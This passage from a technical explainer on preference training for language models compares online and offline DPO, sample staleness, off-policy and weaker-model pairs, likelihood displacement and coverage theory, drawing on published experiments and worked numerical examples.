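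Neural networks tend to need fewer examples to learn simple functions than complicated ones. If people's preferences follow a fairly simple rule, the reward model will probably learn something close to it, and RLHF then needs to consider only the policies that are best for simple rewards. DPO searches a much larger set of policies with the same number of labels. Training a reward model first therefore makes better use of the labels, even though it adds no new information.

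### How well does this explanation hold up?

Reward models much smaller than the policy chose among its samples about as well as reward models of the policy's size, which suggests that judging summaries takes less capacity than writing them. Separate reward models also predicted held-out preferences better than the implicit rewards of DPO policies did.

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* also tested rival explanations, including that extra samples mainly make optimisation easier. If so, sampling responses to many more prompts should have helped, but nearly tripling the number of training examples this way raised the win rate only from 56.1% to 56.6% for the smaller model and from 60.8% to 61.2% for the larger one. New prompts had produced the largest improvement in Li and colleagues' neural-network simulation, but that simulation had only 50 labelled prompts, compared with about 93,000 in the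 summarisation dataset.

The most direct test used tasks where judging a summary should be no easier than writing one. One task limited summaries to two words, so writing them required very little planning. The other scored summaries with ROUGE-L, which measures how much their wording overlaps with a human-written summary that is hidden from the model. A reward model would need the hidden summary to score outputs accurately, and a policy with access to it could simply copy it. The advantage of online training should disappear on both tasks.

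| Task | Policy size | Offline DPO | Online DPO, continuing from the offline policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary summaries | 1.4 billion | 49.7% | 59.3% |
| Ordinary summaries | 2.8 billion | 54.9% | 59.4% |
| Two-word summaries | 1.4 billion | 21.9% | 23.2% |
| Overlap with a hidden summary (ROUGE-L) | 1.4 billion | 0.354 | 0.352 |

The online policies in this table had an extra round of training, but that doesn't explain the difference on ordinary summaries, because a second pass over the offline pairs raised the smaller policy only to 52.2%.

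The results matched the predictions, but other explanations would lead to much the same predictions. A reward model without access to the hidden summary will rank samples poorly, and training on poor rankings shouldn't help, whatever causes the usual gap. The offline pairs for that task were also the best and worst of 25 samples from the SFT policy, so offline training already used data close to the policy. In the two-word task, the reward model was trained on responses written by GPT-4o and then used to rank responses from a much weaker policy.

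Tang and colleagues' shuffling experiment raises a harder objection to the idea that online training helps only by making the reward simpler. A separate preference model, which was easier to train, labeled the shuffled dataset. The offline policy benefited from those labels but still did much worse than the online policy on most datasets. If a simpler reward were the only advantage of online training, the order of the samples shouldn't have mattered.

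The two findings are compatible if a policy needs both good labels and samples close to its current behaviour. The online runs in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* had both, because the samples came from the policy that training started from.

### How old can the samples be?

The data doesn't seem to need to be exactly fresh. When Tang and colleagues shuffled the saved online data a little, the policy did about as well as in the original online run. Performance fell significantly only when they shuffled the data much more.

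This doesn't show how much each step of delay hurts. In a fully shuffled run of 4,000 updates, a batch moves about 1,300 places on average. Half of those moves put a batch earlier in the run, so the policy trains on samples from a later version of itself. In a real training system, delayed samples come only from earlier versions.

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* provides a more realistic case, although it wasn't designed to measure delay. Its online DPO drew every sample before training began. With about 93,000 prompts in batches of 128, the last samples were more than 700 updates old when the policy learned from them. Online DPO still beat offline DPO by about six percentage points. The paper didn't compare this setup with drawing new samples at every update, so we can't tell how much the delay hurt performance.

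Another of its experiments suggests that a new round of sampling is worthwhile. The SFT policy generated all the original pairs, and GPT-4o labelled them. Offline DPO on these pairs won 56.8% of comparisons. New samples from the SFT policy, labelled by a reward model, gave 58.8%. Sampling from the offline DPO policy and continuing its training gave 65.2%. Some of that last gain must come from the extra training, but the gain is much larger than the 2.5 points that a second pass over old pairs added in the earlier experiment.

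It makes more sense to judge the data's freshness by how much its responses differ from the current policy's than by the number of updates, because a policy can change a lot or very little in 700 updates. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* used a learning rate of 0.0000003, about a thirtieth of the rate in Tang and colleagues' main experiments.

In the earlier example, responses A, B and C start with probabilities of 10%, 30% and 60%, and training with $\beta = 0.5$ changes them to 66%, 27% and 7%. The trained policy mostly produces A or B, so the table shows how often different versions of the policy would produce a pair that compares those two. The middle row uses the $\beta = 1$ policy, whose log-probability ratios are halfway between those of the other two policies.

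| Source of the pair | A compared with B | B compared with C |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 6% | 36% |
| Halfway policy | 26% | 21% |
| Trained policy | 35% | 4% |

Samples from the halfway policy contain about three-quarters as many useful comparisons as fresh ones. Samples from the starting policy contain about a sixth as many, and a large share of the labels would go to a choice that the trained policy rarely faces. In this example, a moderate delay therefore does fairly little harm, but a long one loses most of the useful comparisons.

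How much delay harms training also depends on the algorithm. PPO can make several updates from the same sample, and it limits the influence of samples whose probability has changed too much since the policy generated them. REINFORCE, a simpler reinforcement learning method, normally uses each sample once. Tajwar and colleagues found that PPO worked better with reused samples. They also describe a trade-off between drawing more samples and making more updates on existing ones, so the best delay depends partly on which takes less compute.

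An outdated preference model can also mislabel fresh samples. In Tang and colleagues' online runs, the preference model's labels became less accurate as the policy moved away from the original dataset, and win rates against the baseline rose and then fell.

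## When does data from other models work better?

A policy can learn more from other models' pairs than from its own when its own responses are poor, or too similar for it to learn much from comparing them. In the most direct test, Sun and colleagues trained several models on both kinds of pairs in every order. By their summary, on-policy pairs were three times as effective as off-policy pairs for one model and 0.4 times as effective for another.

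### Two rounds of training in four orders

Of the three main models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct had already gone through SFT and RLHF, and Zephyr had gone through SFT only. Phi-2, with 2.7 billion parameters, had only been pre-trained, so Sun and colleagues first gave it one pass of SFT.

The off-policy pairs came from UltraFeedback, a public dataset with four responses to each prompt from a range of language models. Each pair contained the response that GPT-4 scored highest and one of the other three, picked at random. The current policy generated the on-policy pairs by answering each of the same prompts twice. PairRM, a small preference model with 0.4 billion parameters, labelled both kinds of pairs, so they differed only in their responses.

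The researchers then trained each model for two rounds of DPO. They drew on-policy pairs once per round, from the policy at the start of that round. They scored the models on the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval 2, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge and GPT-4's answers as the baseline. The table gives length-corrected win rates in per cent, with first-round gains in brackets.

| Training pairs | Llama-3 | Zephyr | Phi-2 |
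|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.59 | 8.12 | 5.81 |
| Off-policy | 27.73 (+3.14) | 20.77 (+12.65) | 5.97 (+0.16) |
| On-policy | 34.04 (+9.45) | 13.70 (+5.58) | 4.21 (−1.60) |
| Off-policy, then off-policy | 27.83 | 23.77 | 6.44 |
| Off-policy, then on-policy | 40.57 | 33.28 | 4.92 |
| On-policy, then off-policy | 36.36 | 22.22 | 5.73 |
| On-policy, then on-policy | 44.52 | 19.16 | 5.55 |

Llama-3 always gained more from its own responses. Zephyr, however, reached 33.28% with off-policy pairs followed by on-policy pairs, compared with 22.22% in the reverse order and 19.16% with on-policy pairs twice.

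Phi-2 always did better with off-policy pairs, but this is weak evidence. With 805 prompts and a win rate near 6%, the standard error is roughly 0.8 points, and most of the differences are not much bigger than that.

The benchmark also rewards a particular style. One prompt asks for a single word to complete "She was wearing a ____ dress". The original Zephyr answered "Red". After off-policy and then on-policy training, it listed ten kinds of dress, most with a full example sentence. Its responses had also become about three times as long on average. The win rate corrects for length statistically, but some of Zephyr's 25-point gain may still come from a style that GPT-4 rates highly even when it doesn't suit a user who wanted one word.

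### An early stage and a late stage

Sun and colleagues explain these results by dividing preference training into two stages. In the early stage, preference injection, the policy rarely produces responses that the labeller would rate highly. Its own samples therefore provide little information about such responses, and it needs diverse pairs from other sources. In the late stage, preference fine-tuning, the policy can already produce good responses and needs high-quality pairs to improve. On this account, Llama-3 was in the late stage from the start, Phi-2 stayed in the early stage throughout, and Zephyr moved from the early stage to the late one during its round of off-policy training.

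This seems to conflict with Tajwar and colleagues' finding that on-policy sampling helps most when the reference policy is unlikely to produce the best responses. But UltraFeedback already contains good responses from stronger models, whereas a weak policy has to find them by sampling. Zephyr was unlikely to find them with only one batch of samples per round.

The first experiment can't separate the effect of diversity from that of where the responses came from. Sun and colleagues therefore made a third dataset, in which Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered every prompt twice and PairRM labelled the pairs. These pairs were off-policy for Zephyr, but like on-policy pairs, each compared two samples from a single model, so they were less diverse than UltraFeedback's. The Llama-3 responses were also better written. GPT-4 Turbo preferred a randomly chosen one to UltraFeedback's preferred response 58.84%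 of the time, after correcting for length.

| Pairs used to train Zephyr | Gain from the SFT model | Gain after a round of UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 12.65 | 3.00 |
| Llama-3's responses | 5.41 | 8.55 |
| Zephyr's own responses | 5.58 | 12.51 |

In the first round, Zephyr gained almost the same amount from Llama-3's responses as from its own. It gained much more from UltraFeedback, even though that data was of lower quality. In the second round, Llama-3's responses overtook UltraFeedback, as the two-stage account predicts.

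However, Zephyr's own responses beat Llama-3's by another four points in that round. Higher response quality is unlikely to be the reason, because Zephyr's win rate at that point was 20.77%, below the 24.59% Llama-3 had before any of this training. This looks like a real advantage of on-policy sampling, and it appeared only after Zephyr had learned from other models.

"Diversity" also has a narrow meaning here. Sun and colleagues measure it as the average difference in log-probability between the preferred and rejected responses,

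$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\log\pi_\theta(y_w^i\mid x^i)-\log\pi_\theta(y_l^i\mid x^i)\Big]$$

This difference fluctuated widely for UltraFeedback during training and stayed near zero for Llama-3's pairs. But two completely different responses would count as having no diversity if the policy were equally likely to generate them. UltraFeedback's pairs probably also have a larger gap in quality, because each pair contains the best of four responses and a random one of the other three. The control doesn't show whether Zephyr needed more varied responses or just clearer contrasts between good and bad ones.

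### A test for choosing the data

Sun and colleagues propose a boundary test to decide which pairs to use. For each prompt, they take two responses from the current policy and two from the off-policy dataset. The labeller compares each policy response with each off-policy response, making four comparisons per prompt. If the policy's responses win more than half of all comparisons, the policy is in the late stage and should train on its own pairs. Otherwise, it should train on the off-policy pairs.

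Suppose the labeller's scores for three prompts are as follows.

| Prompt | Other models' responses | Policy's responses before training | Wins | Policy's responses after training | Wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 and 0 | 3 and 1 | 3 of 4 | 4 and 3 | 4 of 4 |
| 2 | 4 and 2 | 1 and 0 | 0 of 4 | 3 and 1 | 1 of 4 |
| 3 | 3 and 0 | 2 and 1 | 2 of 4 | 4 and 2 | 3 of 4 |

Before training, the policy wins 5 of 12 comparisons, a score of 0.42, so it should train on the other models' pairs. After a round on those pairs, it wins 8 of 12, a score of 0.67, and should switch to its own. Zephyr's actual scores were similar, at 0.40 before training and 0.66 after a round of training on UltraFeedback. The paper's formula puts the off-policy wins in the numerator, but its results make sense only if the score is the policy's share of the wins. The test used 2,000 prompts and took about 3% as much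 compute as one pass of DPO training.

The test is based on an ideal distribution, $\pi_G(y\mid x)\propto\exp(r^*(x,y))$, which makes a response more probable the higher its oracle reward. The better source of pairs is the one whose probabilities rank responses more nearly as $\pi_G$ does. Nobody can compute those probabilities for a dataset written by many models, so Sun and colleagues assume that each source gives higher probability to its own responses than to the other source's. This held for the policies in 84% to 97% of the comparisons they checked. Under that assumption, they can measure agreement with $\pi_G$ by counting how often one source's responses beat the other's. This count leaves out how well a policy ranks its own responses against each other, which is what it would learn from on-policy pairs.

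Even so, the test worked well. Sun and colleagues also tried Qwen2.5-1.5B and Pythia-6.9B, and repeated the main experiment with SLiC-HF, an alternative to DPO with a different loss. Across all 24 choices between on-policy and off-policy pairs, the test picked the better option 22 times, while always choosing off-policy pairs would have been right 16 times. In several cases, though, the two options differed by less than a point.

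The score made one wrong prediction for Zephyr after a round of on-policy training. At 0.58, it implied that on-policy pairs would work better, but they added only 5.46 points, compared with 8.52 for off-policy pairs. Sun and colleagues blame the low quality of Zephyr's responses, which beat UltraFeedback's preferred responses only 46% of the time when GPT-4 Turbo judged them. That comparison left out UltraFeedback's rejected responses and used a different judge, and either change could have reversed the result. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that a weak or biased preference model can put the boundary in the wrong place.

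The other failure was far more serious. Llama-3 had a win rate of 28.88% after a round of SLiC-HF on off-policy pairs, and its boundary score of 0.66 favoured using on-policy pairs next. Training on those pairs cut the win rate to 12.66%, about half that of the original model. Sun and colleagues suspect the loss function because DPO caused no such collapse, but they did not identify the cause. Comparing the quality of responses can't show whether training on them will be stable.

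### Is "stage" just another word for better data?

In practice, the boundary test checks whether the labeller prefers other models' responses to the policy's own. If it does, the policy should learn from those responses. Sun and colleagues point out that the same policy can be in both stages at once if developers compare it with two different datasets or use two different preference models. The stage therefore depends on the dataset and the labeller as well as the policy, and a policy doesn't simply move from one stage to the other as it trains.

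But better responses seem to help a weak policy only if the pairs also contain a clear enough contrast. UltraFeedback's responses beat the original Zephyr's in 60% of comparisons, and Llama-3's were better than UltraFeedback's. The boundary test would therefore almost certainly have favoured Llama-3's pairs over Zephyr's own, yet both sets produced the same gain.

### Can weaker models supply useful pairs?

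If contrast matters this much, even poor responses should be useful as long as one is clearly better than the other. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that a policy can learn from the difference in quality between two responses, even if both are worse than what it already writes.

In one experiment, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct initially used an average of 5.9 bold section headings per response. Fine-tuning it to imitate responses with three headings reduced the average to 4.4. DPO training on pairs that preferred three headings to two raised it to 81.1, with the model turning nearly every word into a heading. When both responses in a pair had three headings, DPO barely changed the average. DPO pushed the model in the direction of the difference between the responses, far beyond the number of headings in either one.

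Geng and colleagues then applied the idea to Tülu 3, an openly documented model with 8 billion parameters. Its developers had collected responses from strong models and paid about $10,000 for GPT-4o to judge them. Geng and colleagues instead took every preferred response from Qwen 2.5 3B and every rejected one from Qwen 2.5 1.5B, without using a judge. The SFT model averaged 57.2 on 11 benchmarks before preference training. Training it on these pairs raised the average to 63.4, while training it on the original data raised it to 63.0. Even pairs with preferred responses from the 1.5B model and rejected ones from a 0.5B model raised it to 59.3, although the 1.5B model itself averaged only 45.8.

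Their theory uses a much simpler learner, a logistic regression trained to prefer one teacher's labels to another's. Suppose the teachers' parameter vectors have length one and their cosine similarities to the correct vector are 0.3 and 0.1. Both teachers are poor, but subtracting the second vector from the first leaves a component of 0.2 in the correct direction. Training along this difference can improve even a learner with a similarity of 0.8, provided the rest of the difference doesn't reinforce the learner's own errors. Geng and colleagues prove that this usually works in high dimensions, because unrelated errors are nearly perpendicular.

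Larger gaps in quality helped up to about 0.55 points on GPT-4o's five-point scale, after which the gains levelled off. In two clear exceptions, pairing the 72B Qwen model with the 32B or 14B model left the policy worse than before. Both responses in these pairs were much better than the policy's own, and training lowered the probability of both. Geng and colleagues suspect that the policy was learning to avoid good behaviour.

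*Olmo 3* (2025), which describes a family of open language models, uses this method for part of its DPO data. In these pairs, the chosen response comes from Qwen3 32B and the rejected one from Qwen3 0.6B. The larger model also writes longer responses, so the policy could learn to favor length over quality. To prevent this, the developers limited the difference in length to 100 tokens for chat and multi-turn pairs.

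Length is one of many features that can give away which model wrote a response. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, work out how much a fixed pair of models reveals. If the larger model shows some stylistic feature in a fraction $p_c$ of its responses and the smaller one in a fraction $p_r$, then guessing the preferred response from that feature alone succeeds with probability

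$$\tfrac12+\tfrac12\,|p_c-p_r|$$

Suppose the larger model's response is always labeled as preferred. If the larger model uses bullet points 80% of the time and the smaller one 30%, a reward model can pick the preferred response 75% of the time from bullet points alone. More data from the same two models won't remove this bias. Drawing responses from many models weakens it, because the model that uses more bullet points sometimes produces the rejected response.

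Curci and colleagues tested this by replacing the responses in a multi-model dataset with responses from fixed pairs of models. The original dataset raised OLMo2-1B's average on four benchmarks by 4.80 points, while the fixed pairs lowered it by 0.14 points on average. Geng and colleagues, however, found that a fixed pair matched the original data on the related OLMo-2-7B. The experiments differed in policy size and generating models, so the reason for the disagreement isn't clear. Adding more generating models, still without a judge, recovered part of the loss for most of the policies Curci and colleagues tested.

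On-policy pairs avoid this problem because both responses come from the same policy. Before labelling, the two are equally likely to contain bullet points, so bullet points can correlate with the label only through the labeller's preferences.

### Does it depend on the task?

An overall win rate can hide large differences between tasks. *SIMPLEMIX* (Li and Khashabi, 2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO on either UltraFeedback's responses or the model's own, with a 27-billion-parameter reward model labelling both. On AlpacaEval, on-policy training did better on maths and coding prompts, by 5.72 and 7.02 points, but worse on creative writing and personal recommendations, by 2.85 and 3.29 points. The benchmark has only 805 prompts, so each of these categories is small, and the two negative results are less certain than they appear.

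One possible reason is that open-ended prompts have many good answers, but a single model tends to produce only a few kinds. Li and Khashabi note that a policy's responses often begin with the same words. A maths problem usually has one correct answer, so two similar attempts can still differ in whether they are correct.

Across all prompts, neither source had a clear advantage, and an equal mixture of the two beat both. Every method used the same number of pairs.

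| Starting model | Prompts | Before DPO | Off-policy | On-policy | Equal mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | UltraFeedback | 24.36 | 27.87 | 27.28 | 29.41 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | HelpSteer2 | 24.36 | 24.81 | 25.09 | 29.12 |
| Tülu-3-8B-SFT | UltraFeedback | 8.52 | 14.23 | 15.17 | 20.64 |
| Tülu-3-8B-SFT | HelpSteer2 | 8.52 | 14.74 | 15.26 | 21.11 |

The first row is hard to reconcile with Sun and colleagues' results. Their Llama-3 model started from almost the same win rate and gained three times as much from on-policy pairs as from UltraFeedback. Li and Khashabi used a slightly newer version of the model and a much larger labeller, and the two kinds of pairs worked about equally well. The choice of labeller could matter as much as the stage the policy has reached.

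Li and Khashabi also tested whether the policy could produce the missing diversity itself. Sampling at higher temperatures, which makes unlikely words more common, slightly lowered the win rate. Asking the model for different answers lowered it to 21.41%, below its starting point. Both methods made the responses more varied but worse. When they selected subsets of UltraFeedback, an off-policy dataset, choosing the pairs with the highest rewards generally worked better than choosing the pairs that the policy was most likely to have written.

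Outside data can still be a poor substitute for a model's own responses. In *CroCo* (2026), a paper on cross-lingual preference tuning, EuroLLM-9B improved in 10 of 14 settings when it trained on its own responses. When it trained on pairs from aya-3B, a smaller model, its gains never exceeded 1.7 points and were often zero or negative. Aya-3B itself improved in 11 of 14 settings when it trained on its own responses, so its pairs were not useless. *CroCo* attributes the difference to on-policy sampling, not data quality. But these outside pairs all came from one small model, so they were less varied than UltraFeedback's and included no responses from models as strong as its best.

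### Fresh pairs can be too similar

On-policy pairs can also make a policy worse, even with accurate labels. In Tang and colleagues' offline runs, the loss fell even as the preferred responses became less likely, and the same can happen with on-policy pairs. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this drop in probability "likelihood displacement" in *Unintentional Unalignment*. It is harmless if the probability moves to an equally good response, but sometimes it moves to one with the opposite meaning.

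They showed this with one-word answers. After DPO training on a single prompt to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability that OLMo-1B would answer "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 in the worst case, and "Yes" became much more likely. When Llama-3-8B learned to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, while "Maybe", "No" and "Never" rose.

The cause lies in how a language model scores words. It has a vector $W_z$ for each token $z$, and a token's score depends on how well this vector matches the model's internal representation of the prompt. For one-token responses, Razin and colleagues show that training changes the log-probability of $z$ at a rate proportional to

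$$\big\langle W_z,\; W_{y_w}-W_{y_l}\big\rangle$$

plus a term that is the same for every token. Suppose the vectors have just one dimension, running from negative to positive, with "Never" at −3, "No" at −2 and "Yes" at +2. Preferring "No" to "Never" pushes the model in the direction −2 − (−3) = +1. The changes are then −3 for "Never", −2 for "No" and +2 for "Yes". "No" has gained on "Never", as the label required, but "Yes" has gained far more than either.

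For longer responses, Razin and colleagues measure similarity with the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. If $H_w$ and $H_l$ are the sums of the model's internal vectors over the tokens of the preferred and rejected responses, the score is

$$\langle H_w, H_l\rangle-\lVert H_w\rVert^2$$

A higher score means the model represents the responses more similarly. On subsets of UltraFeedback, the preferred response's probability fell more when scores were higher. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict these falls, so responses that are worded differently can still cause displacement.

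In the most worrying experiment, Razin and colleagues used DPO with on-policy pairs to try to make two chat models refuse more unsafe requests, but both models refused fewer. The researchers sampled two responses per request from each model and used a separate model to identify the refusals. They always preferred a refusal to a harmful answer and used PairRM to break ties. After training, the refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT.

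The models already refused most of the requests, so more than 70% of the pairs compared one refusal with another. Useful pairs become rarer as a policy improves. If a model refuses 80% of the time, 32% of its pairs contain one refusal and one harmful answer, but if it refuses 95% of the time, fewer than 10% do. Success here left a policy with hardly any useful comparisons, whereas Sun and colleagues' account would favour on-policy pairs for a policy that already does well.

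Training on off-policy pairs avoided the problem. When Razin and colleagues used responses from a diverse set of models, with human labels, the probability of the preferred responses rose. However, the original on-policy pairs also worked well when they kept only the 5% with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores. Most of those pairs contained a refusal and a harmful answer, and training on them raised refusal rates instead of lowering them.

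## Does sampling from the current policy explore enough?

Sampling from the current policy explores enough if good responses turn up in the first few batches, but it can fail badly if they don't. Theorists have proved that online DPO can need exponentially many rounds to learn anything, because finding a good response can take that long. They have also proved that its error can shrink exponentially fast once it has found good responses.

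### What is coverage?

Both results depend on coverage, which is how well the sampling distribution reaches the responses that the best policy would give. The simplest measure is the largest ratio between the two distributions:

$$C=\max_{x,\,y}\ \frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)}$$

Here $\pi^*$ is the best policy under the RLHF objective, and $\mu$ is the distribution that supplies responses for labelling. $C$ is 1 when the two match, and higher values mean worse coverage. In the running example with $\beta = 0.5$, the best policy gives A 66% of the time and the starting policy gives it 10%, so $C$ is 6.6 when sampling from the starting policy. The halfway policy gives A 34% of the time, so sampling from it lowers $C$ to 1.9.

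On-policy sampling therefore improves coverage as long as training moves towards the best policy. In the earlier example with the underrated response E, training on the wrong score worsened coverage, raising $C$ from about 265 to 22,000.

### When the best response is too rare to find

Online DPO can fail even though every pair is fresh, as Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, prove. Their Proposition 2.1 considers one prompt with two possible responses, and any $\beta$ below $\log(2)/8$, or about 0.087. For each such $\beta$ there is a reference policy from which online DPO can get stuck for $T$ rounds of one pair each, where $T$ is any number up to

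$$\tfrac12 \exp\!\Big(\frac{1}{8\beta}\Big)$$

"Stuck" means that, with at least constant probability, every policy it produces in those rounds has a $J$ at least 1/8 below the best achievable. The limit is about 6 rounds at $\beta = 0.05$ and 134,000 at $\beta = 0.01$.

The proof relies on pairs that contain the same response twice. If both samples are the worse response, the DPO loss is $\log 2$ whatever the policy's probabilities are, so the gradient is zero and the pair doesn't change the policy. The next pair comes from the same policy and is just as unlikely to contain the better response. The argument also applies to iterative and offline DPO.

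Six rounds may sound harmless, but the proposition only gives a minimum, and a rarer response can take far longer to find. Suppose the better response, G, has a reward of 1 and a reference probability of one in a million. The other response, X, has a reward of 0, and $\beta$ is 0.05. The best policy multiplies the odds of G by $e^{1/0.05}$:

$$\frac{\pi^*(G)}{\pi^*(X)} \approx 10^{-6}\times e^{20} \approx 485$$

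The best policy therefore gives G with probability 0.998. But a learner that samples from the reference policy needs about a million responses, or half a million pairs, to get G once on average. Even then, the labeller has a 27% chance of picking X.

A weaker KL penalty makes this worse because it lets the best policy depend on rarer responses. With a reward difference of 1, the best policy gives G at least half the time if G's probability under the reference policy is above a threshold. That threshold is one in 8 for $\beta = 0.5$, one in 22,000 for $\beta = 0.1$, and one in 485 million for $\beta = 0.05$. DPO typically uses $\beta$ between 0.01 and 0.1.

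Xie and colleagues distinguish this problem from that of outdated data. PPO samples from the current policy at every step, but it would fail here too because the current policy has never generated the response it needs to learn about.

### How fast is learning once good responses appear?

Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, study what happens after the search succeeds. They describe each response by a list of features $\phi(x,y)$ and assume that policies have the form

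$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\ \propto\ \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(\theta^\top\phi(x,y)\big)$$

Learning then means finding the weights $\theta^*$ of the best policy. The method is iterative DPO, which trains only on the newest batch in each round.

The first batch has to be large enough to bring $\theta$ somewhat closer to $\theta^*$. The new policy then has better coverage, so the next batch is more informative and brings $\theta$ closer still. If $r_k$ is the distance from $\theta^*$ after $k$ rounds and $n$ is the batch size, the bound on the next distance has roughly the form

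$$r_{k+1}^2\ \propto\ \frac{C(r_k)}{n}$$

where $C(r)$ is the worst coverage of any policy within distance $r$ of the best one.

As a simple example, suppose the starting distance is 10, $C(r) = e^r$, and $r_{k+1}^2 = 100\,C(r_k)/n$, with $n = 100{,}000$ labelled pairs per round.

| Round | Distance before | Coverage (lower is better) | Distance after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 22,026 | 4.7 |
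| 2 | 4.7 | 109 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 1.4 | 0.037 |
| 4 | 0.037 | 1.04 | 0.032 |

By the same formula, 400,000 pairs from the starting policy would leave a distance of 2.3, because their coverage never improves. With rounds of only 20,000 pairs, the bound after the first round is 10.5, which doesn't guarantee any progress. The batch size has to exceed a threshold set by the starting coverage for the bound to guarantee progress.

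The general result has the same pattern. To bring the distance down to $\varepsilon$, any offline method needs at least about $C/\varepsilon^2$ pairs in the worst case, where $C$ is the starting policy's coverage. If $R$ is the largest possible starting distance, on-policy DPO needs about

$$\max\!\Big(C\log\frac{R}{\varepsilon},\ \frac{R^2}{\varepsilon^2}\Big)$$

apart from smaller factors. High precision still costs $1/\varepsilon^2$, but poor initial coverage no longer multiplies that cost. In the example above, the offline minimum for a distance of 0.032 is about 21 million pairs, roughly 50 times as many as the four on-policy rounds used.

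The fourth round in the table achieved little because coverage was already nearly perfect and the batch size limited the precision. Kim and colleagues suggest using larger batches early, when coverage is poor, and again at the end, when precision matters. The batches in between can be much smaller.

These results assume that the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model with the oracle reward, and that the features are rich enough to describe the best policy and stay fixed, although a language model's internal features change during training. They also assume that the best policy keeps some variation in every feature. The sample counts above further assume that the rewards stay within a moderate range.

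### Do the experiments show faster convergence?

Kim and colleagues first trained a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model to summarise Reddit posts, using a 6.9-billion-parameter reward model to label the pairs. On-policy DPO kept improving over five rounds, across five repeated runs. Offline DPO, which made five passes over the pairs from the first round, began to level off or decline after one pass.

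They also trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for general chat. Its length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 31.97% to 39.83%, then 43.16%, then 45.44% over three on-policy rounds. Three passes of offline DPO reached 41.26%.

The comparisons fit the theory but don't test its main claim, which is about the number of labels. In the summarisation experiment, the on-policy runs used five times as many labelled pairs as the offline runs. A fairer test would give offline DPO the same number of pairs, sampled from the starting policy. A win rate also doesn't measure how close a policy is to the best one, so the shrinking gains from round to round can't confirm an exponential rate.

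Another of their experiments shows how a policy can stop exploring in later rounds. REBEL, an on-policy method, trains the policy's log-probability ratios to match differences in a reward model's scores. It measures the KL penalty from the previous round's policy, not from the original reference policy, so the effect of the reward builds up:

$$\pi_K(y\mid x)\ \propto\ \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(K\,r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

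In the running example with $\beta = 1$, the policy gives A 34% of the time after one round and 98% after five. By then, only 4% of the pairs sampled from it contain two different responses.

On AlpacaEval 2, REBEL peaked at 43.81% in the third round and fell to 42.90% by the fifth. A version that subtracts the reward already learned kept improving and reached 44.07%. The difference is small but in the predicted direction.

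### Does greedy sampling make exploration unnecessary?

*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang et al., 2025) makes a stronger claim for simple sampling. The method fits a reward to all the labels so far, finds the best policy for that reward under the KL penalty, and samples the next response from that policy. It adds nothing to encourage unfamiliar responses. The other response in each pair comes from the reference policy, so only half of each pair is on-policy.

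They prove that the total shortfall over $T$ rounds grows only as fast as $\log T$. One reason is that small errors in the learned reward do little harm. If $\hat r$ is the learned reward and $\hat\pi$ is the best policy for it, then

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi)\ \le\ \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat r - r^*)^2\big]$$

where the average is over responses from a policy in between the two. Halving the reward error therefore divides this limit by four. Without a KL penalty, a tiny error can make the policy switch completely from the best response to another one.

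Another reason is that, with rewards between 0 and 1, the KL penalty keeps each response's probability within a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$ of its probability under the reference policy. The reference policy's samples therefore contain some information about every response that could matter.

But "some information" can be very little. The bound on the total shortfall includes the factor $e^{1/\beta}$, which is 2.7 at $\beta = 1$, about 22,000 at $\beta = 0.1$ and 485 million at $\beta = 0.05$. These numbers match those in the search for G because both come from the largest possible change in a response's odds. If rewards ranged from 0 to $R$, the limit on that change would be $e^{R/\beta}$, so doubling $R$ would increase the factor as much as halving $\beta$.

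The offline version is even more sensitive to $\beta$. Its sample requirement contains the factor $(6/\beta)\,e^{2/\beta+1}$, which is about 120 at $\beta = 1$ and $8\times10^{19}$ at $\beta = 0.05$.

Wu and colleagues tested the method on simulated problems with six possible responses and $\beta = 1$. Greedy sampling had only a slightly higher total shortfall than methods with an exploration bonus. At that $\beta$, no response's probability can change by more than a factor of 2.7, so the experiments don't cover cases where the main difficulty is finding a rare response.

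### Why the results don't conflict

Kim and colleagues accept that a learner starting from the reference policy can't avoid the initial search. Their threshold gives a similar result for the example with G and X. They measure coverage by comparing how much the features vary under the two policies. The required batch size grows with $C/\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the smallest variance of any feature under the best policy.

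If the only feature is whether the response is G, the feature's variance is about 0.002 under the best policy and one in a million under the reference policy. Coverage is therefore about 2,050, and $C/\lambda$ is about a million. The fast convergence begins only after roughly a million samples, which is about how many it takes to see G.

In practice, whether sampling from the current policy explores enough depends on how often good responses are this isolated. Suppose a good answer needs two elements, each of which adds 0.5 to the reward and appears independently in one response in 1,000. The two appear together in one response in a million, as rarely as G, but the labeller will see each element separately after about 1,000 responses.

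With $\beta = 0.05$, the best policy multiplies the odds of each element by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. It then includes each element 96% of the time and both of them 92% of the time. A policy that learns about elements separately can therefore produce the full answer often without having seen it before. The simple ratio puts the starting policy's coverage at 915,000, while the feature-based version puts it at 42. (The theorem's threshold is higher than 42 would suggest, because it uses the worst coverage of any nearby policy.)

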